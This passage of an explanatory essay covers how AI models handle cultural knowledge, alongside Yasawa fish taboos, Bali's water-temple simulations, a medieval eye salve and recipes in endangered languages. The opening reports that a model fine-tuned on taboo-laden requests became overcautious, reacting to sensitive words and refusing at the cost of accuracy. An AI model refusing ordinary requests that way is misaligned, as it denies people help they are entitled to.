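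He and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on new disguised requests, each paired with an example answer that refused, explained the taboo and suggested an alternative. The share of English answers that violated a taboo fell from 67.5 to 22.0 per cent, but accuracy on the yes-or-no questions also fell, from 75.6 to 69.0 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to excessive caution, saying the model had started to react to sensitive words and ignore the cultural setting.

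Adding 2,432 questions and answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, largely removed this side effect. Violations in English still fell to 23.3 per cent, and accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent. The remedy worked less well in Spanish, where violations fell only from 65.0 to 39.5 per cent.

The full training set contained only 658 disguised requests, so the model may have needed practice using what it already knew about taboos, and probably did not need to learn thousands of new facts. But GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and judged the results, and its instructions counted an explicit refusal as safe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to refuse in a form that GPT-4o accepted.

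### Are the violation rates too high?

GPT-4o agreed closely with human annotators about which answers were violations, but the definition was strict. An answer counted as a violation if it avoided the offensive part of a request but didn't point out the taboo, or if it carried out the request with a mild warning.

The annotators also had instructions to delete disguised requests that did not produce a violating answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 87 per cent failure rate therefore applies to requests chosen for their difficulty, and its rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

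Some requests may not involve breaking a taboo. For example, one sample request given to the question-writing model was for a short story about two people who smoke together in a Spanish café. Spain bans smoking in public places, but writing the story does not break that ban.

The taboos in the test came largely from travel guides, blogs and language-school websites. The researchers kept a statement if it came from an authoritative source or if at least two statements agreed, and three experts checked the results. But travel writers can copy one another's mistakes, and because they write for visitors, they are more likely to mention what to wear in a Fijian village than which fish a pregnant villager should avoid.

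Developers have since replaced the models in the table, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 leading models on 3,323 norms from 49 countries. Six models were over 97 per cent accurate at classifying norms as universal or specific to a culture, but they gave harmful responses to 40 to 42 per cent of statements that applied norms to the wrong people. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that average recognition of cultural sensitivities across ten leading models dropped from 83.2 to 49.9 per cent, and cites this as a reason to test models on natural tasks.

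*CultureForest* (2026) reports more favorable results. Models writing open-ended answers rarely broke a norm outright and often stayed neutral. The results depend partly on how researchers score neutral answers, since CulShield's judge would count many of them as violations. Models still seem worse at using cultural knowledge than at stating it, but the gap varies greatly between tests.

### Comparing the women with the models

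The women on Yasawa follow a rule even though they only partly know the reason for it, while the models in CulShield can often state a rule and still help somebody break it. This suggests that a model could learn every taboo in an ethnography without acquiring the habit of following them, which is what makes them useful.

The evidence for the two halves of this contrast differs in kind. The women described the taboos in interviews, which resemble CulShield's direct questions. The study's evidence of their behavior is mainly the poisonings they remembered. A record of what pregnant women eat at a feast where somebody else has chosen the fish would be a closer match to the disguised requests.

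The women also have stronger reasons to remember the rule, because they are protecting their own babies and their neighbors will scold them if they forget. A model is answering a stranger's request, and its developers may have trained it mainly to be helpful. The fine-tuning results suggest that different training can close much of the gap, so the gap is weak evidence of a limit on what models can learn from text.

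Neither study shows whether a language model understands what a taboo does. A model could get a perfect score on CulShield by memorizing which acts people forbid and declining to help with them. Many of the rules, such as the one about green hats, have no direct effect on anyone's health.

As with the ash in maize, researchers could test whether a model has recovered the function of the taboos by asking it to predict new cases. A model that extended the Yasawa taboos by resemblance would forbid freshwater eels, as some of the women did. One that connected the taboos with a reef toxin would allow freshwater eels but warn against an unfamiliar large predator from the same reef. Komodo would be a better place for the test because the explanation of the Yasawa taboos is already in print. Researchers could give a model the mothers' rules and a description of the local reef, ask it which fish are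 toxic, and check both the forbidden and permitted species in a laboratory.

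## Balinese water temples and the reading of ritual descriptions

Keeping the fish taboos on Yasawa can lower a pregnant woman's risk whatever her neighbors do, but a shared planting calendar helps only if many people follow it, and a single household may be unable to see the benefit. In Bali, rice farmers who draw on the same river have long used temple rites and meetings to decide when each of them plants. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer used fieldwork and a computer simulation to work out how this timing affects the harvest.

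### Temples along the canals

Balinese farmers grow rice on terraced hillsides, in fields flooded by canals from the island's steep rivers. Each farmer belongs to a subak, an association of farmers who share a water source. A subak has 50 to 400 members and covers from 4 to more than 800 hectares, according to *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* (Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside, 2017).

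Balinese water temples are located along the irrigation system. A shrine stands at each dam that diverts a river into a canal, and a temple stands above each large block of terraces. A regional temple, called a Masceti, serves all the subaks on a larger irrigation system. At Manuaba on the Petanu river, for example, ten subaks with 350 hectares of terraces share a dam. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes how the subaks' representatives meet once a year at the Masceti temple to agree on a planting schedule. The highest temple is at Batur, beside a crater lake. Farmers bring offerings there each year to the Goddess of the Lake and receive guidance on when to start planting.

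Planting dates matter because of pests and water. Insects, rats and plant diseases spread from field to field. If neighboring fields lie fallow at the same time over a large enough area, the pests starve. Lansing and Miller put pest losses at about 1 per cent when farmers harvest together, and at 50 per cent or more when they grow rice continuously. But a dry field needs the most water at the start, when the farmer soaks it. If everyone plants at once, the river runs short, and the farmers downstream suffer most.

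### Two farmers on one river

Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream of the other, who can each plant on date A or date B. A full harvest counts as 1. If they choose the same date, the upstream farmer harvests 1 and the downstream farmer loses a share δ to lack of water. If they choose different dates, both lose a share ρ to pests.

The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together. The downstream farmer agrees only if the loss from pests (ρ) is at least as large as the loss from the water shortage (δ). Otherwise the downstream farmer wants to plant on a different date from the upstream farmer, so the only stable outcome is for both to choose their dates at random. Their combined harvest then averages 2 − δ/2 − ρ, compared with 2 − δ when they plant together.

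Worse pests can therefore increase the total harvest. Suppose that a water shortage reduces a farmer's harvest by 0.4 and pests reduce it by 0.3. The farmers choose their planting times at random and together harvest an average of 1.5. If pest damage rises to 0.5, both farmers want to plant at the same time, which avoids the damage altogether, and the total rises to 1.6. The upstream farmer gets all the gain, while the downstream farmer's average harvest falls from 0.65 to 0.6.

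Sharing water can lead to the same cooperation even if pests get no worse. The upstream farmer could pass on enough water to split the loss of 0.4 into 0.15 for himself and 0.25 for his neighbor. Each would then lose less than the 0.3 he would still lose to pests if the two planted at different times.

Farmers who want to plant together have to agree on a date, and they can do that at a temple meeting. In the two-farmer game, the temple needs no power to punish, because keeping to the agreed date benefits both farmers. Real subaks have many members, and one who takes extra water does little harm to the pest control that protects everyone. Brooks and colleagues note that subaks therefore fine members who steal water and can cut off their supply.

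Farmers understand much of this. In 1998 researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were worse. Those with fields near the top of a subak were split about evenly, while nearly all of those lower down chose water shortages. Six of the subaks formed three upstream-downstream pairs, and in these the upstream farmers worried mainly about pests and the downstream farmers about water. Videotapes of meetings between subak leaders are consistent with these answers. The leaders synchronized planting more widely in years with many pests and less widely in years with little rain.

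### When farmers planted continuously

In the 1970s the Indonesian government wanted to stop importing rice, so it adopted the methods of the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with fast-growing crop varieties, fertilizer and pesticide. On the advice of consultants from the Asian Development Bank, officials required Balinese farmers to grow two or three crops of the new rice a year. According to *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge*, farmers had to start each crop immediately after harvesting the last. By 1977 they had planted the new varieties on 70 per cent of the terraces in south-central Bali.

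Harvests rose at first, but within two years agricultural workers were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations", as Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017) recount in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*. After an insect, the brown planthopper, destroyed crops, officials introduced a rice that resisted it, but tungro virus soon attacked that variety. The next variety resisted the virus better but succumbed to a fungus. Some areas lost nearly all their crop, and output dropped sharply between 1982 and 1985. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

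In 1985 the public works department of Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed poor harvests on farmers abandoning the shared planting calendar. It reported that farmers with enough water were planting all year round, while those without enough were planting with no common schedule. Harvests began to recover only when farmers went back to planting at the same time. The development bank's evaluators later accepted the department's explanation.

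The episode suggests that timing mattered, but other things had changed along with the calendar. The new varieties were often more vulnerable to pests, and pesticides also kill the insects that eat pests. Some critics have also argued that the main insect pests were a much smaller threat before the 1960s, in which case controlling them could not have been the calendar's original use. But Balinese manuscripts and colonial records describe earlier plagues of rats. Measuring the effect of timing required varying it while holding everything else constant.

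### What fieldwork could establish

Lansing came to Bali in 1979 to study religious ritual, but the farmers he met wanted to talk about their failing rice. In 1983 he returned to study how the temples affected farming. *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution*, a teaching case by Wei, Burnside and Che-Castaldo based on his research, describes how he followed a subak leader at work, talked with priests and farmers, and attended the annual festival at Batur with representatives of more than 200 subaks.

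Some anthropologists had already suggested that the rites coordinated farm work, since a water-opening ceremony begins the irrigation period and a harvest ceremony ends it. But when Lansing compared the order of the rites in different subaks, he found that it did not always match the work in the fields and that it varied between regions. Someone with only descriptions of the ceremonies would have struggled to work out how they were connected to the harvest.

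When the rice failed, the priests and farmers told officials that the temple system shared out water and controlled pests. The officials dismissed this as resistance to change. They were wrong to ignore it, but the account did not prove that the temples did these things, since people often credit their own temples with good harvests. It also didn't show whether groups of the size the temples organized did better than larger or smaller ones, which no farmer could learn from a single hillside.

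### A simulation of 172 subaks

Lansing and Kremer's simulation, published in 1993, covered the 172 subaks along the Oos and Petanu rivers in south-central Bali. For each month, it calculated rainfall, river flow past twelve dams, rice growth and pest numbers in every subak.

Janssen and Anderies (2007) rebuilt the program and explained its rules in *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems*. If the subaks ask for more water than their dam can supply, each request is cut by the same proportion. A crop that gets 100 per cent of the water it needs in the first month, 90 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third averages 80 per cent, so its yield falls by 20 per cent. Pests breed in each subak and spread to as many as four adjacent subaks that have fewer pests.

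To check these rules, the researchers entered actual rainfall and the schedules the subaks had followed, then compared the predicted yields with two harvests from 1989. The correlation was about 0.90, where 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the real yields.

They then varied only the schedules. In some runs each subak planted independently, in others all 172 planted together, and in others they planted in the groups that the temples organized. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 newspaper article reprinted by the irrigation institute IWMI, reports the results of seven such arrangements. Pests eventually destroyed as much as the entire crop when every subak planted independently, while the temple groups had the best combination of high yields, few pests and efficient water use. This held for both traditional and Green Revolution rice. These runs are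 the strongest evidence for the function of the temple schedule, because they separate timing from the other changes of the 1970s.

In a further experiment, Lansing and Kremer tested whether such groups could form without a planner. Each subak started with a random schedule. At the end of every simulated year, it compared its harvest with those of its four nearest neighbors and, if any had done better, copied the schedule of the best one. This rule used no information about pests or rivers.

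A subak that happened to plant at the same time as a neighbor would tend to lose less to pests, so others nearby would copy its schedule and the group planting together would grow. But as it grew, more subaks would need water in the same month, and shortages would reduce their harvests. A subak on the edge of the group might then do better by copying a neighbor in a different group. Groups would stop growing at roughly the size where the extra harvest lost to water shortage equaled the harvest saved from pests.

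The schedules settled within ten simulated years. Wei and colleagues report that the average harvest rose from 4.9 to 8.6 tons per hectare, and that the final map of schedules closely resembled the real temple pattern. Lansing and Miller later reran the simulation with different levels of pest damage. When pests did little harm, only a few adjacent subaks planted together, but at the level of damage found in Bali, large blocks formed along the tributaries.

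In an article from the Santa Fe Institute, Lansing says that such a pattern was almost inevitable in the simulation. Some resemblance between the simulated groups and the real temples is unsurprising, however, because both had to fit the same two rivers.

### Rice terraces seen from space

The 2017 follow-up replaced the map of real subaks with a square grid of 100 by 100 farms. Each farm follows one of four irrigation schedules, and its harvest is

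harvest = 5 − *a* ÷ (0.1 + *p*) − *b* × *w*

Here *p* is the share of farms within two squares that follow the same schedule, and *w* is the share of all farms on the grid that do. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much damage pests and water shortages cause.

In one run *a* was 0.5 and *b* was 9.6. The schedules start out random, so about a quarter of a farm's near neighbors and a quarter of all farms share its schedule, and the average farm harvests about 5 − 1.4 − 2.4, or 1.2. If all its near neighbors adopt its schedule while the grid as a whole stays evenly divided, it harvests about 5 − 0.5 − 2.4, or 2.1, which is almost double, without any extra water.

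Farmers on the grid reached nearly this level by copying the best of their four neighbors. After ten rounds, or five years at two crops a year, patches of many sizes had formed and the harvest barely improved further. Copying whatever most neighbors did worked about as well, even though it doesn't involve comparing harvests. Copying a random neighbor worked less well.

Lansing and colleagues compared these patches with satellite images of six rice-growing regions, in which color shows whether a field is growing, ready to harvest, flooded or drained. Patch sizes in both the images and the model followed a power law, with many small patches and a few very large ones. In the Gianyar region, for example, doubling the minimum size roughly halved the number of patches that reached it.

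The match depended on setting *b* to about 20 times *a*, where neither pests nor water shortages dominate. Because the researchers identified this ratio partly by comparing the model with the images, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They acknowledge that power laws have many possible causes and also appear in patches of wild vegetation in dry regions. Milikich (2023), in *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns*, calls the result "not entirely conclusive" and proposes using radar and optical images to follow fields through the whole cropping cycle. That could show whether neighboring fields stay synchronized or only looked alike on the day of the image.

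In *Bali's ancient rice terraces*, Gandica (2021) restates the trade-off using mathematics from physics and finds it plausible that thousand-year-old irrigation systems have come close to the best possible arrangement. But having a long time to improve a system doesn't guarantee that people improved it.

### Disputes about copying, kings and temples

Janssen and Anderies tested how much the success of copying depended on the details of the 1993 simulation. They randomly added and removed routes by which pests could spread between subaks, and ran each version a hundred times for a hundred simulated years. When they added routes, the copying subaks planted at the same time across areas too large for the water supply, and harvests fell. They conclude that copying suits only "a very particular density" of pest routes, and that its success may be an artifact of this one ecosystem. They add that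 nobody has a systematic account of how real subaks make decisions.

This is a serious objection to treating local copying as a general method for managing rivers. It matters less for the claim that the temple schedule works on the Oos and the Petanu, because that claim rests on the runs that compared schedules directly.

Brooks and colleagues also point out that the models cannot explain how farmers came to form subaks or plant in step, because they begin with farmers who already do both. Some scholars argue that kings and lords built dams, directed the water and used the temples to hold on to their subjects. Brooks and colleagues find the evidence for organization by the farmers more convincing, but think both farmers and rulers could have played a part. A ruler who took a share of the crop would also have had reason to spread a schedule that raised yields.

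The simulations also don't show what the rites themselves contribute. Lansing and colleagues say that their 2017 model needs no temples or ritual calendar, because its farmers reach good schedules by copying alone. Real ceremonies might make agreements easier to reach or make people less willing to cheat, but none of these simulations measured that. During the Green Revolution, farmers kept up the ceremonies after they had given up the schedule, and the crops still failed, which is evidence that the rites could not protect the harvest without the timing.

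### Language models that read about rituals

Anthropologists have described thousands of rituals, too many to study each as closely as Lansing studied Bali's. If language models could extract the important facts from these descriptions, researchers could compare rituals across many societies. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (January 2026), Goodall, Shilton and colleagues tested seven models on 567 texts about rituals from 73 cultures. The median text was about 650 words long.

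The models had to code 121 features. The main set of 115 included whether people danced, whether they endured pain and how strongly the ritual stirred their emotions. The other six recorded whether people sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison. Six models received the text and a definition of each feature. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, received only details such as the ritual's name and source, and could search the web. It did no better than the others.

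Goodall and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the features a model reports that are really there. Recall is the share of the features really there that the model reports. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because most features are absent from most rituals. Suppose that 16 of 100 rituals include dancing, and that a model predicts dancing in 20, of which 8 are correct. Its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44, yet it is correct for 80 of the 100 rituals because it usually gets the ones without dancing right. A model that always predicted "no dancing" would be correct for 84 rituals, but its F1 would be 0.

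| What the models coded | F1 |
|---|---|
| All features in the main set, best average | 0.41 |
| Type of ceremony, and movements such as dancing, best models | above 0.60 |
| Psychological discomfort, emotional arousal and similar features | below 0.30 |
| The six features of acting in unison, best average | 0.54 |

DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B tied for the best average on the main set. Goodall and colleagues suggest that models did better on types of ceremony and movement because ethnographers usually state them outright. An ethnographer will normally write that a ceremony is a funeral, but a reader may have to infer how frightened the participants were.

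People find some of these judgements difficult as well. Two people independently coded the six features of acting in unison for every ritual, and they agreed 89 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both would often answer "absent". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved. For example, if chance alone would produce 74 per cent agreement, 89 per cent covers 15 of the remaining 26 points, a kappa of 0.58. The coders' actual kappa averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.92 for singing in unison to 0.25 for miscellaneous movements in unison.

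These figures apply only to the six features. A single expert coded nearly all of the main set, so the score of 0.41 mostly measures agreement with one person, and nobody knows how well a second expert would have done. Some of the models' apparent errors could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text, but not all of them, because the models also fell short on singing, where the people almost always agreed.

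The people tended to overlook features that were present, while most of the models tended to report features that were absent, especially in longer texts. Goodall and colleagues did not fine-tune the models or give them a codebook with worked examples, either of which might have helped. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

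### From types of ceremony to effects on the harvest

One of the categories in which the models did best was "ritual function". The name could easily mislead, because in this dataset it means the type of ceremony, such as a funeral, an initiation or a rite for a newborn. A model can identify every funeral without knowing whether funerals do anything for the people who hold them. The study therefore did not test whether models can find an adaptive function, such as the temple schedule's effect on pests.

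A test of that would need rituals whose effects researchers have measured independently, including some for which careful measurement found no benefit. If half of the rituals had a benefit and a model claimed one for all of them, its recall would be 1, its precision 0.5 and its F1 0.67, which would look like success next to 0.41. The test should therefore also report how often a model credits a benefit to rituals that have none.

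Questions about Bali could test a model's predictions against the simulation and the farmers' records. The model would have to predict whether the groups that plant together should grow or shrink if pests become less harmful, and what should happen in a dry year. Researchers could also give it a map of the 172 subaks and their water sources, with the temples removed, and ask it to divide the subaks into groups that should plant together. They would then run its schedule through the simulation and compare the harvest with the one from the real temple groups.

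The model should answer twice, first with only the map and the facts about rainfall, rice and pests, then with descriptions of the temple rites added. If the descriptions did not improve its answers, the model would be working from the ecological facts and would have recovered nothing from the ritual.

Lansing's work is so well known that a current model could recall it. A model trained only on text from before 1979 could not, though part of the answer was already in print. A colonial irrigation engineer wrote in 1918 that when water ran short, farmers took turns in an order they settled at monthly meetings. It would be harder for such a model to work out that sharing the water also helps starve the pests.

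A river system that nobody has studied this way would be a still better test, because researchers could record the model's predictions before measuring anything. They should also ask at least two anthropologists who know the region the same questions, since even trained coders often disagreed about whether the people in a text were moving in unison.

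## Recipes: a medieval eye remedy and the cooking of endangered-language communities

Researchers have tried to reconstruct a recipe from *Bald's Leechbook*, a medical manuscript from tenth-century England. They cannot question the healer, as Lansing could question the priests and farmers who ran Bali's temple system, so anything the healer knew but did not write down is lost unless they can work it out.

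### A salve with missing instructions

The recipe treats a "wen", or lump, in the eye. The healer pounds garlic with an equal amount of *cropleac*, another plant of the onion family, and adds wine and ox bile in equal amounts. The mixture stands in a brass vessel for nine nights. The healer then strains it through a cloth and applies it to the eye at night with a feather. The recipe gives no reason for any of these steps. The lump was probably a sty, an infection of an eyelash follicle. The bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* causes most styes today.

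Harrison, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *A 1,000-Year-Old Antimicrobial Remedy with Antistaphylococcal Activity*, had to guess at much of the procedure when they made the salve in a laboratory. Nobody is sure which plant *cropleac* was, so they made one version with onion and another with leek. They could not tell whether the recipe called for as much garlic as wine, or whether the healer measured by weight or by volume, so they used equal volumes of everything. They used glass bottles with small squares of brass inside instead of a brass vessel. They kept the bottles in a refrigerator because they thought steady cold was closer to the conditions in an unheated medieval room than the changing temperature of a laboratory.

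### What the salve does to bacteria

The researchers tested the salve on biofilms, which are dense layers of bacteria in a protective slime, grown in artificial wounds made of collagen. Freshly made salve killed about 99 per cent of the *S. aureus*. Salve that had stood for nine days left only between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 alive, so the wait reduced the number of survivors by a factor of at least a hundred. The fresh salve also hadn't been in contact with brass, but this probably didn't matter, because leaving out the brass made no difference when the researchers removed one ingredient at a time.

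| Left out | Effect of the onion version | Effect of the leek version |
|---|---|---|
| Garlic | None | None |
| Wine | None | None |
| Onion or leek | Weaker | Weaker |
| Bile | Weaker | As strong as the full recipe |
| Brass | As strong as the full recipe | As strong as the full recipe |

None of the ingredients had a significant effect on its own. Someone who tested them separately would have concluded that the recipe was useless.

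*Anti-biofilm efficacy of a medieval treatment for bacterial infection* (Furner-Pardoe, Anonye and colleagues, 2020) reports that 62 of 75 batches of the onion version killed more than 99.9 per cent of the bacteria in the biofilm. Leaving out any of the four ingredients weakened the salve. Leaving out the wine weakened it as much as leaving out the garlic, although wine alone killed almost no bacteria. The researchers suggest that the wine's alcohol may draw useful compounds out of the plants, or that its acidity may activate them.

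*Characterization of the antibacterial activity of Bald's eyesalve* (2018) had proposed a simpler explanation, attributing the effect to allicin, a compound that forms when garlic is crushed. Furner-Pardoe and colleagues found that garlic alone worked nearly as well as the full salve against free-floating bacteria, which are much easier to kill than those in biofilms, but did nothing to the biofilms. Pure allicin, at a slightly higher concentration than in the salve, killed between 99 and 99.9 per cent of the bacteria in a biofilm, while the salve left none that the researchers could detect. The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they used different tests. Brennessel and colleagues had found the salve ineffective in 2005, but Harrison and colleagues point out that the published account does not explain how that team prepared it.

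More recent work suggests why a mixture might be useful. Orababa, Furner-Pardoe and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the mechanism of action of a historical antimicrobial* that the salve damages bacterial membranes and interferes with the chemical signals that *S. aureus* uses to coordinate infection. The team exposed three species of bacteria to rising doses of the salve or an ordinary antibiotic for 14 days. By the end, the bacteria could grow in 2 to 256 times the antibiotic dose that had originally stopped them, but in no more than four times the original dose of the salve. The researchers want to develop a defined mixture of compounds and do not propose using the salve itself in clinics.

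The experiments show that the salve kills bacteria, but not that it cured styes. The closest test to a real infection used wound tissue from infected mice. Soaking the tissue in the salve for four hours reduced the bacteria about tenfold. Styes also tend to clear up by themselves, so a medieval healer would have struggled to tell an effective salve from a useless one.

Harrison and colleagues argue that healers probably built the recipe through observation, since its effect depends on combining the ingredients. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the recipe because its ingredients looked promising. Another Old English remedy requires a virgin to fetch water from a spring that flows east. One success with a recipe chosen this way is weak evidence of how often medieval recipes worked.

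### Ingredients that healers often combined

*Data Mining a Medieval Medical Text Reveals Patterns in Ingredient Choice* (Connelly, del Genio and Harrison, 2020) looked for patterns across a whole book, the *Lylye of Medicynes*, a fifteenth-century English translation of a treatise by Bernard of Gordon, who taught medicine in Montpellier. The researchers built a database of 396 recipes containing 747 different ingredients. They merged spellings and synonyms by hand, so that *venegre* and *acetum* both counted as vinegar.

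They then treated the ingredients as a network, linking any two that appeared in the same recipe. An algorithm divided the network into groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. If two ingredients have *k*₁ and *k*₂ links, and the network has *m* links in total, the number of links to expect between them by chance is

expected links = *k*₁ × *k*₂ ÷ 2*m*

The full network had 3,073 links. The expected value would be about 0.59 for two popular ingredients with 60 links each, and about 0.016 for two rarer ones with ten links each. A link between the rarer pair is therefore much stronger evidence of a deliberate combination. The researchers repeated the analysis at six thresholds, ignoring more of the weak links each time, and looked for ingredients that stayed together.

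Three pairs of ingredients stood out: frankincense with sumac, white lead with burnt copper, and aloe with sarcocolla, a Persian gum that healers usually steeped in breast milk. Honey, vinegar, bile and pomegranate blossom stood out individually. The researchers excluded the metals and tested most of the rest on four species of bacteria, using acetic acid in place of vinegar and combining the aloe with breast milk.

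Acetic acid and frankincense killed all four species, and honey killed three. The fourth, *Enterococcus faecalis*, survived honey and bile separately but not together. When the researchers added a mixture of aloe and breast milk to honey, the honey no longer killed two of the three species it had killed alone. They also made a mouthwash from a recipe in the book, which killed all four species, as expected, since it contained acetic acid.

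The network could not have separated the helpful combinations from the harmful one, because it shows only which ingredients healers combined, and they had many reasons for combining them. Honey, for example, makes a bitter mouthwash easier to swallow, and water and sugar are among the most common ingredients in the book. Published science was not a reliable guide either. The researchers reviewed it and found little good evidence that frankincense kills bacteria, and one study had rated it very poor. All these tests used free-floating bacteria, so even the successful combinations would need testing on biofilms.

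A language model could search far more medical books than three researchers can. But if it learned only which ingredients healers combined, it would learn the useless combinations along with the useful ones. Researchers could test whether it had learned more by adapting the proposed cassava test and having the model predict the effect of leaving out each ingredient of an untried recipe.

### What the researchers learned from nettles

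Making a remedy can also reveal a function that a reader would not think to look for. *A case study of the Ancientbiotics collaboration* (Connelly, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of medieval remedies that identified fresh nettles as a treatment for infected wounds. Many recipes mention nettle "juice", which could mean liquid squeezed from the plant, water from boiling it, or a mixture of ground herbs and liquid.

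When the scientists pounded nettles with vinegar, expecting juice, the leaves soaked up all the liquid. The nettles did not harm bacteria, but the vinegar they had absorbed killed all of them. The researchers suggest that healers used the leaves partly to hold medicine against a wound. Someone searching only for an antibacterial compound in nettles would have missed this use.

The medical herbalist Frances Watkins later used her practical experience of preparing plants to get 12.5 milliliters of juice from 50 grams of freshly picked nettle tops. Medieval authors may have left out such details because they expected their readers to have similar experience.

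### Recipes in ten endangered languages

Many cooks have never written down their recipes. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes from 368 women and 26 men in eastern India, who between them speak ten languages on UNESCO's endangered list. These range from Ho, with about a million speakers, to Kaman Mishmi, which is critically endangered.

The cooks used a phone app to photograph the ingredients, the utensils and each step. Afterwards they added written or spoken captions, and almost two thirds of the steps have a spoken explanation. They also gave details such as the season for a dish and how to store it. The project paid $8.68 for each recipe.

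A photograph might show something the caption leaves out, such as how finely the cook ground the rice. But the cooks decided what to photograph, so the collection could still miss details that seemed too ordinary to include.

The researchers asked six language models to translate some of the written recipes into English. Without background information, most of the translations were too inaccurate to use, but they usually read well. The researchers call this "fluent falsehood". Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the six, turned a curry of star fruit and fish into one of bamboo shoots and fish. Models replaced the silkworms in Bodo recipes with mushrooms or ordinary meat. They repeatedly translated "jhingi", which resembles the Hindi word for prawn, as prawns or shrimp. In one Ho recipe, the cook fries drumstick pods with tomatoes, but the machine translation included soap nuts among the ingredients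 and an instruction to wait for the elderly to wake up.

The models did much better when the researchers gave them information about the language and its speakers, some sample translations, and advice on preserving local terms. Mistral Small's score rose from 1, the lowest possible, to at least 4 out of 5. But some errors remained, such as Gemini adding a chopping board, which these cooks almost never use, to a list of utensils.

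The test used only three recipes per language. Two other models scored most of the translations by comparing them with human translations, and people checked a sample. Nobody cooked from the translations. Naming the wrong vegetable might only spoil a curry, but omitting a step from a recipe for bitter cassava could leave the meal poisonous.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

The ELR-1000 recipes contained the information, but the models had trouble reading it. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested what models had already learned. Igbo has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria. The researchers and native speakers wrote 296 questions, in both English and Igbo, about food, family, funerals and other parts of Igbo life. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts.

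Each question came in two forms. In one, the model chose from four answers. In the other, it explained the answer in two to four sentences, and a native-speaking linguist marked the explanation. On 59 questions used in both forms, GPT-4o mini chose the right answer 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2 and 26.0 per cent. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5 per cent correctly.

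Guessing cannot explain this gap. A model that knew 2.3 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would choose correctly only about 27 per cent of the time. The models must often have recognized the right answer or ruled out the wrong ones. Ruling them out may have been fairly easy, because each wrong answer represented a particular misunderstanding. For example, one wrong answer for a proverb about sharing within the extended family recommends strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism", which a model could reject without knowing the proverb.

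Translation was not the main problem either. For six of the eight models, asking the question in Igbo made no clear difference to the accuracy of the explanations, which was already very low in English, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations were more accurate in Igbo. Asking in Igbo mainly made the writing worse.

The marking may have been harsh. Only one person marked the explanations, under instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. That person also gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail, which suggests a single overall judgement. Even so, counting partly correct answers would hardly narrow the gap, because GPT-4o mini received at least partial credit for only about seven of its 177 explanations. The study also used older and mostly small models, and newer ones may explain more.

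Models can also be weak on a tradition with many books. Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine, has ancient texts, university degrees and written examinations. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 74,166 questions in English and Hindi, mostly from Indian examinations. GPT-4o answered 76.5 per cent of the law questions correctly but only 59.7 per cent of those on Ayurveda, even though Ayurveda had the largest share of easy questions. Models did particularly badly on Panchakarma, a group of cleansing treatments. But they were also weak on human rights, so unfamiliarity with old traditions cannot be the whole explanation.

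More than 90 per cent of these questions were multiple choice, so the scores may overstate what models could explain. Answers also earn marks for matching what students learn about a treatment, whether or not the treatment helps patients.

### What more text could supply

The ELR-1000 results suggest that even a few pages about a language can prevent many errors. Models could likewise learn what a broken kola nut means from more texts by Igbo speakers, since people can explain this in words. Joshi and colleagues caution that about a hundred recipes per language may be enough to test models but not to improve them. Some dishes also depend on wild plants that grow for only part of the year, so collectors would have to return in other seasons.

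More recipes would help less with the eye salve. Another manuscript might show which plant *cropleac* was, or give the amount of wine. But more copies would not show whether the nine-day wait mattered, just as cassava recipes that all include the same step do not show whether that step matters. Healers also could not have written down the salve's effect on biofilms, because they did not know that bacteria existed.

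*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the assumption that enough data will eventually include all the cultural knowledge AI systems need. Much Indigenous knowledge is barely recorded in digital form, and outsiders often wrote the records that exist. Training on more of the web could therefore repeat outsiders' accounts without adding what community members know. Azin and colleagues searched 417 publicly available documents about the Canadian Arctic for references to Indigenous knowledge, using categories they had developed with Inuit partners. They plan to have communities check the results before an AI system uses them.

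### Who decides what to record

Some knowledge is missing because people have chosen not to share it. Collins counts such secrets as relational tacit knowledge. A developer who finds no recipe for a ceremonial dish cannot tell from its absence whether nobody has asked for it or the community has refused to share it.

Many Indigenous communities claim the right to make this decision. The claim is usually called Indigenous data sovereignty, a community's right to govern how others collect, see and use data about its land, culture and knowledge. In Canada, First Nations assert this right through the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published a broader set, the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

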